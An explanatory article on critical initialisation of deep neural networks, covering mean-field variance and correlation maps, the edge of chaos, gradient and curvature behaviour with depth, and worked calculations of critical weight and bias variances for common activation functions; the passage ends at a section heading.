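# Critical initialisation of deep networks: choosing starting weights that preserve the geometry of the data through depth

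## Random deep networks and what depth does to their inputs

Critical initialisation is a way of choosing the random starting weights of a deep neural network so that its layers neither squeeze different inputs together nor scatter similar ones. A neural network computes a function by combining many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers, one after another. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes how practitioners make this function useful in two steps. They first draw the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, at random from a simple distribution. They then adjust the parameters until the output is close to the desired one on a set of training data. Initialisation is the first step, in which the practitioner chooses the variance of the random draw rather than the individual weights.

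Depth amplifies the effect of that variance because each layer changes the distance between two inputs by some factor, and these factors multiply. If every layer multiplies a small squared distance by 0.9, about half a per cent of it remains after 50 layers; with a factor of 1.1, it grows 117-fold. Critical initialisation sets the average factor to one. This choice also affects training. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that the gradients that steer training shrink or grow from layer to layer by the same factor as small distances between inputs.

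### The network and its random weights

In a fully connected network every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. It forms a weighted sum of them and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, h. The neuron then applies the activation function φ, a fixed nonlinear function of one number, and passes the value on. For neuron i of layer ℓ+1, in a network with N neurons in each layer (its width), this reads

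hᵢˡ⁺¹ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼˡ) + bᵢ

where the sum runs over the N neurons of layer ℓ. Two activation functions will come up again and again: tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which returns zero for a negative number and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without some such nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

At initialisation, the weights and biases in every layer are drawn independently. Each weight W comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σw²/N, and each bias b from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σb². Once the activation function is fixed, only σw² and σb² remain to be chosen.

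The weight variance is divided by N because each pre-activation is a sum of N terms, and the variances of independent terms add. Without the division, the pre-activations in a layer of 1,000 neurons would have a variance about 1,000 times too large, and nearly every tanh neuron would be on the flat part of its curve. With the division, the sum has variance σw² times the average of φ(h)² over the previous layer, whatever the width. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) give this as the reason for the scaling in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. The scaling also means that a given σw² describes the same kind of network at width 100 and at width 10,000.

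### Why wide layers are predictable

For a single input, each pre-activation h in a layer is a sum of many independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum gets closer to a Gaussian as the number of terms grows. The values of h across a wide layer therefore form a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

Caesar (2026) notes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that, with Gaussian weights, each pre-activation is exactly Gaussian at any width once the previous layer is fixed, because a weighted sum of Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian. Width affects only the variance of that Gaussian, which contains an average over the N neurons of the previous layer. This average differs from one random network to the next by a relative amount of order 1/√N, very roughly 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000.

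These fluctuations vanish in the limit of infinite width, called the mean-field limit, so an expectation over a Gaussian variable, written E[·], can replace every average over neurons. Two networks with the same σw² and σb² still have different weights and compute different functions, but they have the same effect on the quantities that matter here, the size of an input and the similarity of two inputs.

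### One input: the variance map

The signal size q is the mean square of a layer's pre-activations for one input. In the mean-field limit the signal size of one layer determines that of the next through the variance map F:

F(q) = σw² E[φ(√q z)²] + σb²

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, so √q z has the distribution of the current pre-activations. The formula takes the mean of φ(√q z)², multiplies it by the weight variance and adds the bias variance. The first layer acts on the raw data, to which φ has not been applied, so its signal size is σw² times the mean square of the input's components, plus σb².

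Applying F repeatedly gives the size of a signal at each depth. For tanh, Poole and colleagues distinguish three cases. Without biases, every signal shrinks towards zero if σw² is below one. If σw² is above one, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the same nonzero size. With any nonzero bias variance, all signals again settle at a single nonzero size, because each layer adds new bias that keeps the signal from dying out. This steady size, q*, satisfies F(q*) = q*. In Poole and colleagues' calculations, the signal size often came close to q* within four layers from any starting size, and simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curves well.

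ReLU behaves differently because multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. It sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square, so F(q) = σw² q/2 + σb². Without biases, each layer multiplies the signal size by σw²/2, so the signal shrinks towards zero when σw² is below two, grows without bound when it is above two, and keeps its size when it equals two.

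### Two inputs: the correlation map

If all tanh signals end up at the same size q*, two inputs can differ only in the directions of their pre-activation vectors. The correlation c measures how similar these directions are. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it equals one for identical inputs and zero for vectors at right angles.

Because both inputs pass through the same weights, their pre-activations at any neuron form a pair of Gaussian variables with correlation c. Once both signals have size q*, such a pair can be built from two independent standard Gaussians z₁ and z₂ as

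u₁ = √q* z₁ and u₂ = √q* (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂)

and the correlation in the next layer is

(σw² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*

This is the correlation map. The bias term in the bracket makes inputs more alike, since a neuron adds the same bias to every input. Large weights make inputs less alike by pushing pre-activations onto the curved part of φ.

Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. The slope of the map at that point is the stretch factor χ1 = σw² E[φ'(√q* z)²], where φ' is the derivative of φ. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by this factor. Nearby inputs therefore draw together in the ordered phase, where χ1 < 1, and move apart in the chaotic phase, where χ1 > 1. The pairs (σw², σb²) with χ1 = 1 form the boundary between the two phases, called the edge of chaos or critical line.

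A worked case makes the phases concrete. Let φ be the error function erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh for which the expectation has a closed form: E[erf(u₁) erf(u₂)] = (2/π) arcsin(2q*c / (1 + 2q*)). Fix the bias variance at 0.2 and compare two weight variances. At σw² = 0.9 the steady signal size is 0.5 and χ1 is 0.66. At σw² = 3.05 they are 2 and 1.29. Iterating the correlation map for a similar pair of inputs and a dissimilar pair, both already at the steady signal size, gives these correlations:

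| Phase and pair | Start | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, similar pair | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordered, dissimilar pair | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chaotic, similar pair | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Chaotic, dissimilar pair | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

In the ordered network, all inputs end up as practically the same vector. In the chaotic network, the similar pair becomes less correlated and the dissimilar pair more correlated, until both approach a correlation of about 0.50. A deep chaotic network therefore also loses the geometry of its inputs, because all pairs of non-identical inputs approach the same correlation, which depends on the weight and bias variances and not on the data. Poole and colleagues describe how this final correlation changes as the weights of a tanh network grow at fixed bias. It is one throughout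 the ordered phase, starts to fall at the edge of chaos, and drops towards zero once the weights are much larger than the biases.

Correlations take longer to settle than signal sizes, about 20 layers compared with four in the tanh networks that Poole and colleagues examined. Schoenholz and colleagues measured both rates for σw² between 0.1 and 3.0, starting pairs of inputs at signal size 0.8 and correlation 0.6. Both quantities approached their final values exponentially, but the number of layers needed for the correlation grew without limit near the edge of chaos, while the number needed for the signal size stayed finite and much smaller. This is why theorists can treat the signal size as already settled when they analyse how distances change.

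### A circle of inputs

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs fill almost none of that space because most combinations of pixel values are noise. Successive images of an object turning slowly in front of a camera, for example, trace out a curve. A low-dimensional set like this, on which the data lie, is called a data manifold. How depth changes the manifold follows from how it changes pairs of points on it.

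Poole and colleagues studied the simplest closed curve, a circle. They placed it in the first layer's pre-activations, in a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions, with a radius that matched the steady signal size. The correlation between two points on the circle is then the cosine of the angle between them. Points about 18 degrees apart start at 0.95 and points about 78 degrees apart at 0.20, so the table above shows how their correlations change with depth. In the ordered phase, the whole circle contracts to a point. In the chaotic phase, even close neighbours move apart, until any two points have much the same correlation.

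Poole and colleagues calculated that each layer multiplies the squared length of every small piece of the curve by χ1, and so multiplies the length of the whole curve by √χ1. For the two erf networks in the table, 20 layers would shrink the circle to under two per cent of its original length in one case and stretch it about thirteenfold in the other. Because the variance map keeps every point at the same distance from the origin, the stretched curve cannot become a larger circle and has to wind and fold instead. When Poole and colleagues sent the circle through simulated tanh networks and projected the fifth and tenth layers down to three dimensions, the curve was visibly more tangled at large weight variance.

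### Where the idea comes from

The physics is older than deep learning. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a network whose elements act on one another continuously in time through random, asymmetric couplings. Their mean-field theory, exact for infinitely many elements, predicted a transition from a stationary phase to a chaotic one at a critical value of the gain, which sets how strongly the elements drive each other. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, describes the transition as going directly from rest to chaos, with the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby states separate, rising gradually from zero. In a layered network, depth takes the place of time and the logarithm of χ1 corresponds to that exponent. The correspondence is imperfect because a recurrent network keeps running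 with the same couplings, whereas a layered one has new weights in each layer and stops after the last. Poole and colleagues therefore call the chaos in layered networks transient.

Practitioners came to the same problem by looking for a weight variance at which deep networks would train at all. LeCun initialisation, from the late 1990s, gives each weight a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, so σw² = 1 in the notation used here. But Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found that a heuristic still in common use amounted to σw² = 1/3, so that in the nearly linear regime each layer cut the signal's variance to a third. They worked out that preserving the signal in the forward pass requires a weight variance of 1/n_in, while preserving the gradient in the backward pass requires 1/n_out, where n_in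 and n_out are the widths of the layers before and after the weights. As a compromise they proposed 2/(n_in + n_out), which again gives σw² = 1 when the widths are equal.

That calculation assumes a nearly linear activation function, which ReLU is not. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) corrected for the half of the signal that ReLU removes and arrived at a variance of 2/n, or σw² = 2. They also pointed out that small errors compound, since a network that mis-scales its signal by a factor β in each layer mis-scales it by βᴸ after L layers. For one image-recognition network with ten convolutional layers, they calculated that the standard deviation usually used at the time, 0.01, would make the gradient at the second of these layers about 17,000 times smaller than their rule would.

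All three rules are based on the size of a single signal or gradient. The mean-field papers of 2016 and 2017 also compared two inputs, which let them describe how the geometry between inputs changes with depth. Poole and colleagues derived the correlation map and the two phases. Schoenholz and colleagues used the phases to predict how deep a network can be and still train, and listed Glorot and Bengio among those who had already explored initialisation at the edge of chaos. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) extended the analysis to networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

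## What must equal one, and which parts of the geometry this preserves

A wide linear network, in which φ(h) = h, needs only one condition to preserve the geometry of its inputs when it has no biases, namely σw² = 1. Each layer multiplies the signal size q by σw². The same factor applies to the difference between two inputs, because a linear layer maps a difference as it maps an input. At σw² = 1, the network therefore preserves the size of every input and the distance and angle between every pair.

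Roberts and Yaida note that in a linear network the inner product of two inputs in one layer depends only on their inner product in the layer before, which limits the correlations the network can develop between them. A nonlinear φ removes that limit but replaces the single condition with two, because the signal size depends on an average of φ² and small differences depend on an average of φ'². In general, no single value of σw² satisfies both conditions.

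### The size condition and the stretch condition

The signal size must stay the same from layer to layer, which happens at the steady value q*, where F(q*) = q*. With zero bias, dividing both sides by q* gives σw² E[φ(√q* z)²]/q* = 1. If φ(x) = x, the average equals q*, so the condition is again σw² = 1.

For the stretch condition, take two inputs whose pre-activations h and h + u differ by a small vector u. At neuron i of the next layer they differ by

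Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ [φ(hⱼ + uⱼ) − φ(hⱼ)] ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ'(hⱼ) uⱼ

The bias drops out because both inputs receive the same one. Squaring this sum and averaging over the weights leaves (σw²/N) Σⱼ φ'(hⱼ)² uⱼ², since products of different weights average to zero. If u is unrelated to h, the average of φ'²u² equals the average of φ'² times the average of u². The layer therefore multiplies the squared distance by χ1 = σw² E[φ'(√q* z)²], and it preserves small distances if χ1 = 1.

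The correlation map leads to the same factor. By Price's theorem, a standard result on Gaussian pairs, E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] changes with the correlation c at the rate q* E[φ'(u₁)φ'(u₂)]. Dividing this rate by q*, multiplying by σw² and setting c = 1 gives χ1 as the slope of the map for nearly identical inputs. The two derivations must agree because the squared distance per neuron between two inputs of size q* is 2q*(1 − c), or 2q*ε.

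Singh and Singh (2026), in *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*, work out the values for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05. Both conditions hold at σw² = 1.761, where the steady signal size is 0.570. E[φ²] is then 0.295, so the weights contribute 1.761 × 0.295 = 0.520 to the signal size and the biases contribute the remaining 0.050. E[φ'²] is 0.568, and multiplying it by 1.761 gives one.

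The bias is necessary here. An unbiased tanh network would need σw² = 1.93 to hold the signal at 0.570, and its stretch factor would be 1.10, well into the chaotic phase. Caesar derives the general rule from an inequality for Gaussian averages. For an odd function such as tanh, q E[φ'²] exceeds E[φ²] unless the function is linear. Weights large enough to maintain the signal without a bias are therefore too large to preserve small distances. Smaller weights with some bias can satisfy both conditions.

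### Differences in size fade

The derivation of χ1 assumed that the difference between two inputs is unrelated to the signal. That assumption fails when the inputs differ only in size, like a photograph and a dimmer copy of it, because their difference points along the signal. The variance map F governs this case. If the signal size starts slightly off its steady value, at q* + x, the next layer moves it to about q* + F'(q*)x, where F' is the slope of F.

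To find the slope, differentiate E[φ(√q z)²] with respect to q. For any smooth function f, the derivative of E[f(√q z)] is half of E[f''(√q z)]. With f = φ², whose second derivative is 2φ'² + 2φφ'', this gives

F'(q*) = σw² E[φ'²] + σw² E[φφ''] = χ1 + σw² E[φφ'']

On the critical line the slope is 1 + σw² E[φφ'']. The tanh curve bends towards the horizontal axis on both sides of zero, so φ and φ'' have opposite signs and the second term is negative. Schoenholz and colleagues use this to explain why signal sizes settle much faster than correlations, even where χ1 is close to one.

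In the tanh network with σb² = 0.05, the slope is about 0.52, so each layer roughly halves a difference in signal size, and about 0.1 per cent of it is left after ten layers. A little of the information passes into the direction of the signal. When a difference is fully aligned with the signal, Caesar's formula for partly aligned differences gives a factor of 0.34, instead of one, for its squared length. Of that 0.34, 0.27 still lies along the signal and 0.07 is at right angles to it, where later layers preserve it. Summed over all layers, about a tenth of the original squared distance survives as a difference in direction.

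A network can therefore satisfy χ1 = 1 and still forget how large its inputs were. Roberts and Yaida ask for more. They call F'(q*) the parallel susceptibility and require it to equal one as well, which is the condition for a critical point in the strict sense. They find three ways in which this can happen:

- In linear and ReLU networks the variance map is a straight line through the origin, so each input keeps whatever size it had.
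- For tanh and the sine function, the signal size decays towards zero as a power of depth. For tanh this happens at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0, where the size after ℓ layers is about 1/(2ℓ).
- For SWISH and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, the size approaches a nonzero value, again as a power of depth.

Even for tanh at its critical point, all inputs end up with nearly the same size. They converge slowly there, but exponentially fast anywhere else on the critical line.

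*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) describes how to estimate both factors without integrals, using finite differences on the forward pass. For the size factor, one multiplies a layer's pre-activations by a number slightly above one and compares the resulting change in their mean square before and after the next layer. In the paper's networks, which combine tanh with Swish, both factors were below one when tanh dominated and above one when Swish did. Near the balance point, both were about one in every layer.

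### From lengths to volumes

Data usually vary in more than one way. Images of an object may differ in its position, its angle and the lighting, and each adds a dimension to the data manifold. For a manifold with K dimensions, χ1 determines how the volume of each small piece changes with depth.

Let x₁ to x_K be coordinates on the manifold. Varying one of them while holding the others fixed moves the pre-activation vector h in some direction, the tangent vector e_a = ∂h/∂x_a. The K × K table of inner products g_ab = (1/N) e_a · e_b is the metric. Its diagonal contains the squared lengths of the tangent vectors, and the other entries contain the angles between them. The next layer turns each e_a into W(φ'(h) e_a), where the product with φ' acts neuron by neuron. Averaging over the weights as before gives

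g_ab → σw² (1/N) Σⱼ φ'(hⱼ)² e_aⱼ e_bⱼ = χ1 g_ab

Every entry changes by the same factor, so the layer enlarges or shrinks a small patch equally in all directions and keeps its angles. Such a transformation is called conformal. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018) prove this for wide layers in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*. Poole and colleagues' result for the length of a curve is the case K = 1.

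The volume of a small patch is proportional to the square root of the determinant of g. Each layer multiplies the K × K matrix g by χ1, which multiplies its determinant by χ1ᴷ and the volume by χ1^(K/2). This holds when all inputs on the manifold have equal norm, so that they lie on a sphere and every tangent vector is at right angles to the signal. A direction in which the norm changes would shrink faster. The layers must also have at least K neurons, since a narrower layer maps some directions on the manifold to zero.

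Volume is very sensitive to χ1 because of the exponent. For K = 10 and 100 layers, the total factor is χ1⁵⁰⁰. At χ1 = 0.98 about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the volume is left, and at χ1 = 1.02 the volume has grown about 20,000-fold. Lengths change far less, to 36 per cent and 270 per cent of their original values. To keep the volume within a factor of e of its original value over L layers, χ1 must be within about 2/(KL) of one, which is 0.002 here. In a network of finite width, the typical volume falls even at χ1 = 1.

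### Gradients obey the same factor

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss, the number that measures the network's error. The network computes these derivatives from the last layer back to the first. Write δᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i. By the chain rule, neuron j of layer ℓ has

δⱼˡ = φ'(hⱼˡ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ δᵢˡ⁺¹

The forward pass multiplies a small difference u by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix with entries Wᵢⱼ φ'(hⱼ), and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of that matrix. Averaged over the weights, each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the gradient by χ1 = σw² E[φ'²], the same factor as in the forward pass. After 100 layers, the squared length falls to 13 per cent of its value at the output if χ1 = 0.98, and grows about sevenfold if χ1 = 1.02.

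Schoenholz and colleagues show that when layers differ in width, the mean square per neuron is also multiplied by N_{ℓ+1}/N_ℓ, because the same total is spread over a different number of neurons. The derivative with respect to a single weight is δᵢ times φ(hⱼ), so its scale also depends on the signal. In a network of constant width, weight gradients are similar in size across layers only if the signal size is steady and χ1 is one.

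This derivation treats its terms as independent, which is not strictly true because the backward pass uses the same weights that produced the pre-activations in the forward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues handle this with an approximation, treating the two sets of weights as separate random draws. Caesar gives a stronger argument, based on the fact that a random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors. If the gradient starts in a random direction at the output, its squared length therefore varies from one random network to the next exactly as the squared distance between two similar inputs does, whatever the width. The gradient of an actual loss does not have a random direction, but in Caesar's simulations on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, it followed the same law within the margin of error.

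Both forward and backward through the network, χ1 is an average over all ways of perturbing a layer. The layer may stretch a particular perturbation more or less than this average, and the spread depends on whether the weight matrices are Gaussian or orthogonal.

### Curvature accumulates

A manifold can change shape even if its metric survives 100 layers, just as a sheet of paper keeps all its lengths and angles when crumpled. Poole and colleagues measure this kind of change by tracking the curvature 1/R of a curve, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point. They scale R by √N so that the result does not depend on the width N.

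As a point moves along the curve at constant speed, its pre-activation vector has a velocity v and an acceleration a. The curvature is the length of a divided by the squared length of v. The next layer turns the velocity into W(φ'v) and the acceleration into W(φ''v² + φ'a). The term φ'a carries over the existing bending, while φ''v² comes from the bend in φ itself, so the layer bends even a straight line.

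In mean squares, the inherited part contributes χ1 times the old squared acceleration. The new part contributes 3χ2 times the square of the old squared speed, with χ2 = σw² E[φ''(√q* z)²]. The three is the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian. Since the squared speed itself changes by χ1, dividing gives Poole and colleagues' recursion:

1/R² → 3χ2/χ1² + (1/R²)/χ1

At χ1 = 1, each layer preserves the squared curvature it receives and adds 3χ2, so the squared curvature grows linearly with depth. A circle at the steady signal size starts with a squared curvature of 1/R² = 1/q*. In the tanh network with σb² = 0.05, 1/q* is 1.75 and χ2 is 0.569, so each layer adds 1.71 and the squared curvature reaches about 172 after 100 layers. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the radius of curvature falls from about 24 to 2.4, while the curve keeps its length.

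Curvature alone can mislead, because shrinking a loop increases its curvature. Poole and colleagues also measure the distance that the tip of the unit tangent vector travels as it moves around the curve. This total turning is 2π for a circle of any size, so it measures bending independently of scale. Its square is proportional to the squared length times the squared curvature. The next table shows the results of their recursions over 20 layers for the erf networks used earlier, with a bias variance of 0.2, and for the critical network with the same bias variance.

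| Phase | σw² | Length of the curve | Squared curvature | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.9 | × 0.016 | 2.0 → 31,000 | × 2.0 |
| Critical | 1.79 | × 1 | 0.96 → 49 | × 7.2 |
| Chaotic | 3.05 | × 13 | 0.50 → 9.0 | × 56 |

The ordered network has the highest curvature because the circle has shrunk almost to nothing, though the circle's tangent turns only twice as much as at the start. In the chaotic network, stretching straightens old bends as fast as the layers add new ones, so the squared curvature levels off at 3χ2/(χ1(χ1 − 1)). The curve keeps getting longer at that curvature, so its total turning grows exponentially. On the critical line, total turning grows only as the square root of depth. Simulations by Poole and colleagues with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched the predicted curvature and length.

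Amari and colleagues reach the same conclusion for manifolds of higher dimension. Without the scaling by √N, each layer adds only a small curvature, whose square is of order 1/N. At χ1 = 1 nothing removes this curvature, so it grows without bound with depth, while lengths and right angles stay the same.

### Second and higher derivatives

Singh and Singh look at the same bending as a property of the function that the network computes. They take networks with a single number x as input and ask how the derivatives of the pre-activations with respect to x behave at initialisation. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the variances of the first, second and third derivatives. For a smooth odd activation function such as tanh, once the signal size has settled,

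v₁ → χ1 v₁ and v₂ → χ1 v₂ + 3χ2 v₁²

Dividing the rule for v₂ by the square of the new v₁ gives the curvature recursion of Poole and colleagues. When χ1 = 1, v₁ stays constant and v₂ grows by 3χ2 v₁² per layer. The variance of the third derivative grows quadratically with depth, and after L layers it is close to (45/2) χ2² v₁³ L² for large L.

Squaring the second derivative produces a cross term with the factor φ'φ''. The average of this term is not zero, even though φ'φ'' alone averages to zero for an odd φ, because φ'φ'' and the derivatives it multiplies both depend on the pre-activation. For the second derivative, another correction exactly cancels the cross term's average. For the third, Singh and Singh find that dropping one such term would leave out a contribution equal to 29 per cent of the total growth per layer at layer 256.

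A test of the laws used 16 tanh networks with 65,536 neurons per layer and 256 layers. The variance of the first derivative did not change measurably with depth. The variance of the second derivative grew by 0.172 ± 0.009 per layer, against a prediction of 0.170, and the quadratic coefficient for the third was 0.25 ± 0.04, against a prediction of 0.23. Between depth 8 and depth 512, the variances of the second, third and fourth derivatives grew by factors of 23, 590 and 18,000, so their typical sizes (the square roots of the variances) grew by factors of about 5, 24 and 134.

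Some losses contain these derivatives, though an ordinary classifier's does not. A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation, and its loss measures how far the network's derivatives are from satisfying that equation. Explicit score matching, a method for fitting probability distributions, uses second derivatives of the logarithm of the modelled density. For such losses, a deep network on the critical line starts with some terms far larger than others, and the imbalance grows with depth and with the order of the derivative. Denoising and sliced score matching avoid the problem because they need only first derivatives.

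Choosing different variances does not help. The first derivative shrinks towards zero if χ1 is below one and grows exponentially if χ1 is above one. The only other way to stop the growth of v₂ is to make χ2 zero, which requires φ'' to be zero almost everywhere, as it is for ReLU. The network's second derivative is then also zero almost everywhere, whatever its weights, so it cannot satisfy a second-order equation point by point. Singh and Singh conclude that the architecture has to change. If each layer adds its output, multiplied by 1/√L, to its input, the variance of every derivative stays bounded. In their simulations, the factors of 23, 590 and 18,000 fell to 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2.

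These results hold at initialisation and for a single input number. Singh and Singh cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that physics-informed networks lose accuracy as they get deeper and attributed this to the initialisation. The growth laws could plausibly explain the loss of accuracy, but Singh and Singh did not train any networks to test this.

### Distant inputs draw together

The factor χ1 is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1, so it describes only inputs that are nearly identical. For a pair further apart, the bend in the map matters. Applying Price's theorem a second time gives the second derivative of the map at c = 1 as σw² q* E[φ''²], or q*χ2. In terms of the decorrelation ε = 1 − c, the map up to second order is

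ε → χ1 ε − κε², with κ = ½ q* χ2

On the critical line the first term leaves ε alone and the second reduces it. Each layer then adds about κ to 1/ε, and after ℓ layers

ε_ℓ = ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ)

Caesar calls this the compression of input similarities. It holds for every smooth activation function, but a kink like ReLU's leads to a different power of ε and a different law.

For the tanh network with σb² = 0.05, κ is about 0.162. A pair of inputs with ε = 0.5 is 60 degrees apart, and a pair with ε = 0.1 is 26 degrees apart. After 100 layers, the formula gives ε = 0.055 and 0.038, or angles of about 19 and 16 degrees. The ratio of the two decorrelations falls from 5 to less than 1.5. The cubic term that the formula omits would slightly weaken this compression, mainly for the wider pair.

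For large depths, ε approaches 1/(κℓ) whatever its starting value. In the example, 1/(κℓ) is 0.06 after 100 layers, which corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees. Pairs of inputs that start much closer together than this hardly change. For instance, two inputs 5 degrees apart lose about 6 per cent of their squared distance. Pairs that start much further apart all end up about 20 degrees apart, so the network mostly loses the information about which of them were more alike.

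A network can therefore preserve volume and still lose much of the distance between far-apart inputs. On a circle of inputs in this network, the arc between two points 60 degrees apart keeps its length through all 100 layers, but the straight-line distance between its ends falls to a third. The arc fits into the smaller space by bending, which is why χ2 appears in both the growth of curvature and κ. A classifier usually has to separate inputs from different classes, which may be far apart, so it needs more than χ1 equal to one.

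In the chaotic phase, the local and global pictures differ even more. Every small piece of a curve grows without limit, yet the correlation map sends any two distinct inputs to the same final distance apart. Amari and colleagues point out that these predictions cannot both hold for a real network, because a continuous curve contains infinitely many points and a space of N dimensions can hold at most N + 1 points that are all equally far apart. They trace the contradiction to the order of the limits, since the theory takes the width to infinity before increasing the depth. At finite width, the curve stays continuous and becomes intricately folded, almost like a fractal, and the distances between its points only come close to the common value.

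## Computing the critical variances for a given activation function

Every point on the critical line has its own steady signal size q*, so the simplest way to find a point is to choose q* first and then solve for the variances. This takes two averages over a standard Gaussian z:

V = E[φ(√q* z)²] and P = E[φ'(√q* z)²]

The stretch condition σw² P = 1 fixes the weight variance. The size condition q* = σw² V + σb² then fixes the bias variance:

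σw² = 1/P and σb² = q* − V/P

Caesar computes the averages by Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces an average over z with a weighted sum over well-chosen values of z. It uses 160 values, which is more than a smooth function needs, but a handful is too few. For tanh at q* = 0.57, five values give σw² = 1.65 and σb² = 0.10, while the correct variances are 1.761 and 0.050.

### Tanh worked through

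For tanh, a sum over evenly spaced points also works and can be done in a spreadsheet. The sum has 19 terms, one for each z from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, and each term is the function's value at z multiplied by 0.5 e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). At q* = 0.57 this gives V = 0.2953 and P = 0.5679. The weight variance is therefore 1/0.5679 = 1.761 and the bias variance is 0.570 − 0.520 = 0.050, the same values as in the tanh network used earlier.

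Two checks remain. The bias variance must not be negative, or no critical point exists at this q*. The steady value must also be stable, because the formulas guarantee χ1 = 1 only for a signal of size q* and do not guarantee that signals of other sizes approach it. With the two variances above, the variance map takes a signal of size 1 to 0.744 and one of size 0.4 to 0.470, both closer to q* = 0.570. The slope F'(q*) is 0.52, and small deviations die out when the slope is between −1 and 1.

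The same calculation gives other points on the tanh line. The slopes for every row except q* = 0.57 follow from Caesar's tabulated values of 1 − F'.

| q* | σw² | σb² | F'(q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.094 | 0.00013 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 1.255 | 0.0024 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 1.578 | 0.024 | 0.60 |
| 0.57 | 1.761 | 0.050 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | 2.153 | 0.151 | 0.39 |

For small q*, the bias variance is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so V and P need several more correct digits than the bias variance itself. Caesar's expansion, σb² ≈ (4/3)q*³, is a useful check when q* is small. The preferred row depends on the depth of the network.

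### Starting from the bias variance

Someone who has already settled on a bias variance needs the calculation in the other direction. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, give an iteration for this. Start at q = 0 and repeat

q ← σb² + V(q)/P(q)

until q stops changing, then set σw² = 1/P(q). Their plots and formulas use the standard deviations σb and σw, so the ReLU point appears as (0, √2) and not as (0, 2).

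Hayou and colleagues prove that the method finds the critical line if φ(0) = 0, φ'(0) ≠ 0, V is non-decreasing in q, and P is non-increasing in q. The last two conditions make the right-hand side a non-decreasing function of q, so the iterates increase from zero to the smallest solution. In general, a solution exists only for bias variances below some limit, but for tanh and similar bounded functions, every bias variance has a critical weight variance. ELU, which equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x, also meets the conditions.

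The iteration can be slow because, for tanh, each step changes q by at most σb². With σb² = 0.05, the first values are 0.050, 0.100 and 0.149, and q takes about 40 steps to reach 0.570 to three decimals. With σb² = 0.00013, the iteration takes at least several hundred steps. Solving q − V/P = σb² by bisection is faster.

### Which activation functions have a critical point

The next table applies the formulas to eight common activation functions. Pairs are written as (σw², σb²). The last column uses the stricter definition of Roberts and Yaida, which also requires F'(q*) = 1.

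| Activation function | Where χ1 = 1 with a steady signal | Strict critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Point (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| tanh | Line from (1, 0), through (1.761, 0.050) | (1, 0) only |
| ReLU | Point (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Leaky ReLU, slope α for negative inputs | Point (2/(1+α²), 0); 1.9998 for α = 0.01 | The same |
| GELU | Line from (4, 0); stable only for q* above 3.56 | (1.983, 0.173), half-stable; (4, 0), unstable |
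| SiLU (Swish) | Line from (4, 0); stable only for q* above about 14.3 | (1.988, 0.555), half-stable; (4, 0), unstable |
| Sigmoid | None for q* below about 46 | None |
| Softplus | None | None |

ReLU has only a single critical point because its kink is at zero and has no intrinsic scale, so V/q* and P both equal one half at every signal size.

The functions at the bottom of the table fail because they are not zero at zero. Caesar notes that φ(0) = 0 is enough to make σb² non-negative at every q*. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), equals one half at zero. Its V is therefore at least 1/4, while its P is at most 1/16, so V/P is at least 4 and a small q* would require a negative bias variance. The bias variance stops being negative only when q* reaches V/P, at about 46, where the weight variance is about 103 and nearly every neuron is saturated. Caesar's statement that no point of the sigmoid's line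 has a non-negative bias variance is therefore slightly too strong.

Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), has no critical initialisation because V/P exceeds q* at every signal size. Softplus is larger than ReLU everywhere, so V exceeds q*/2. Its derivative is the sigmoid, whose mean square, P, is always below one half.

### The classes, and where the two definitions disagree

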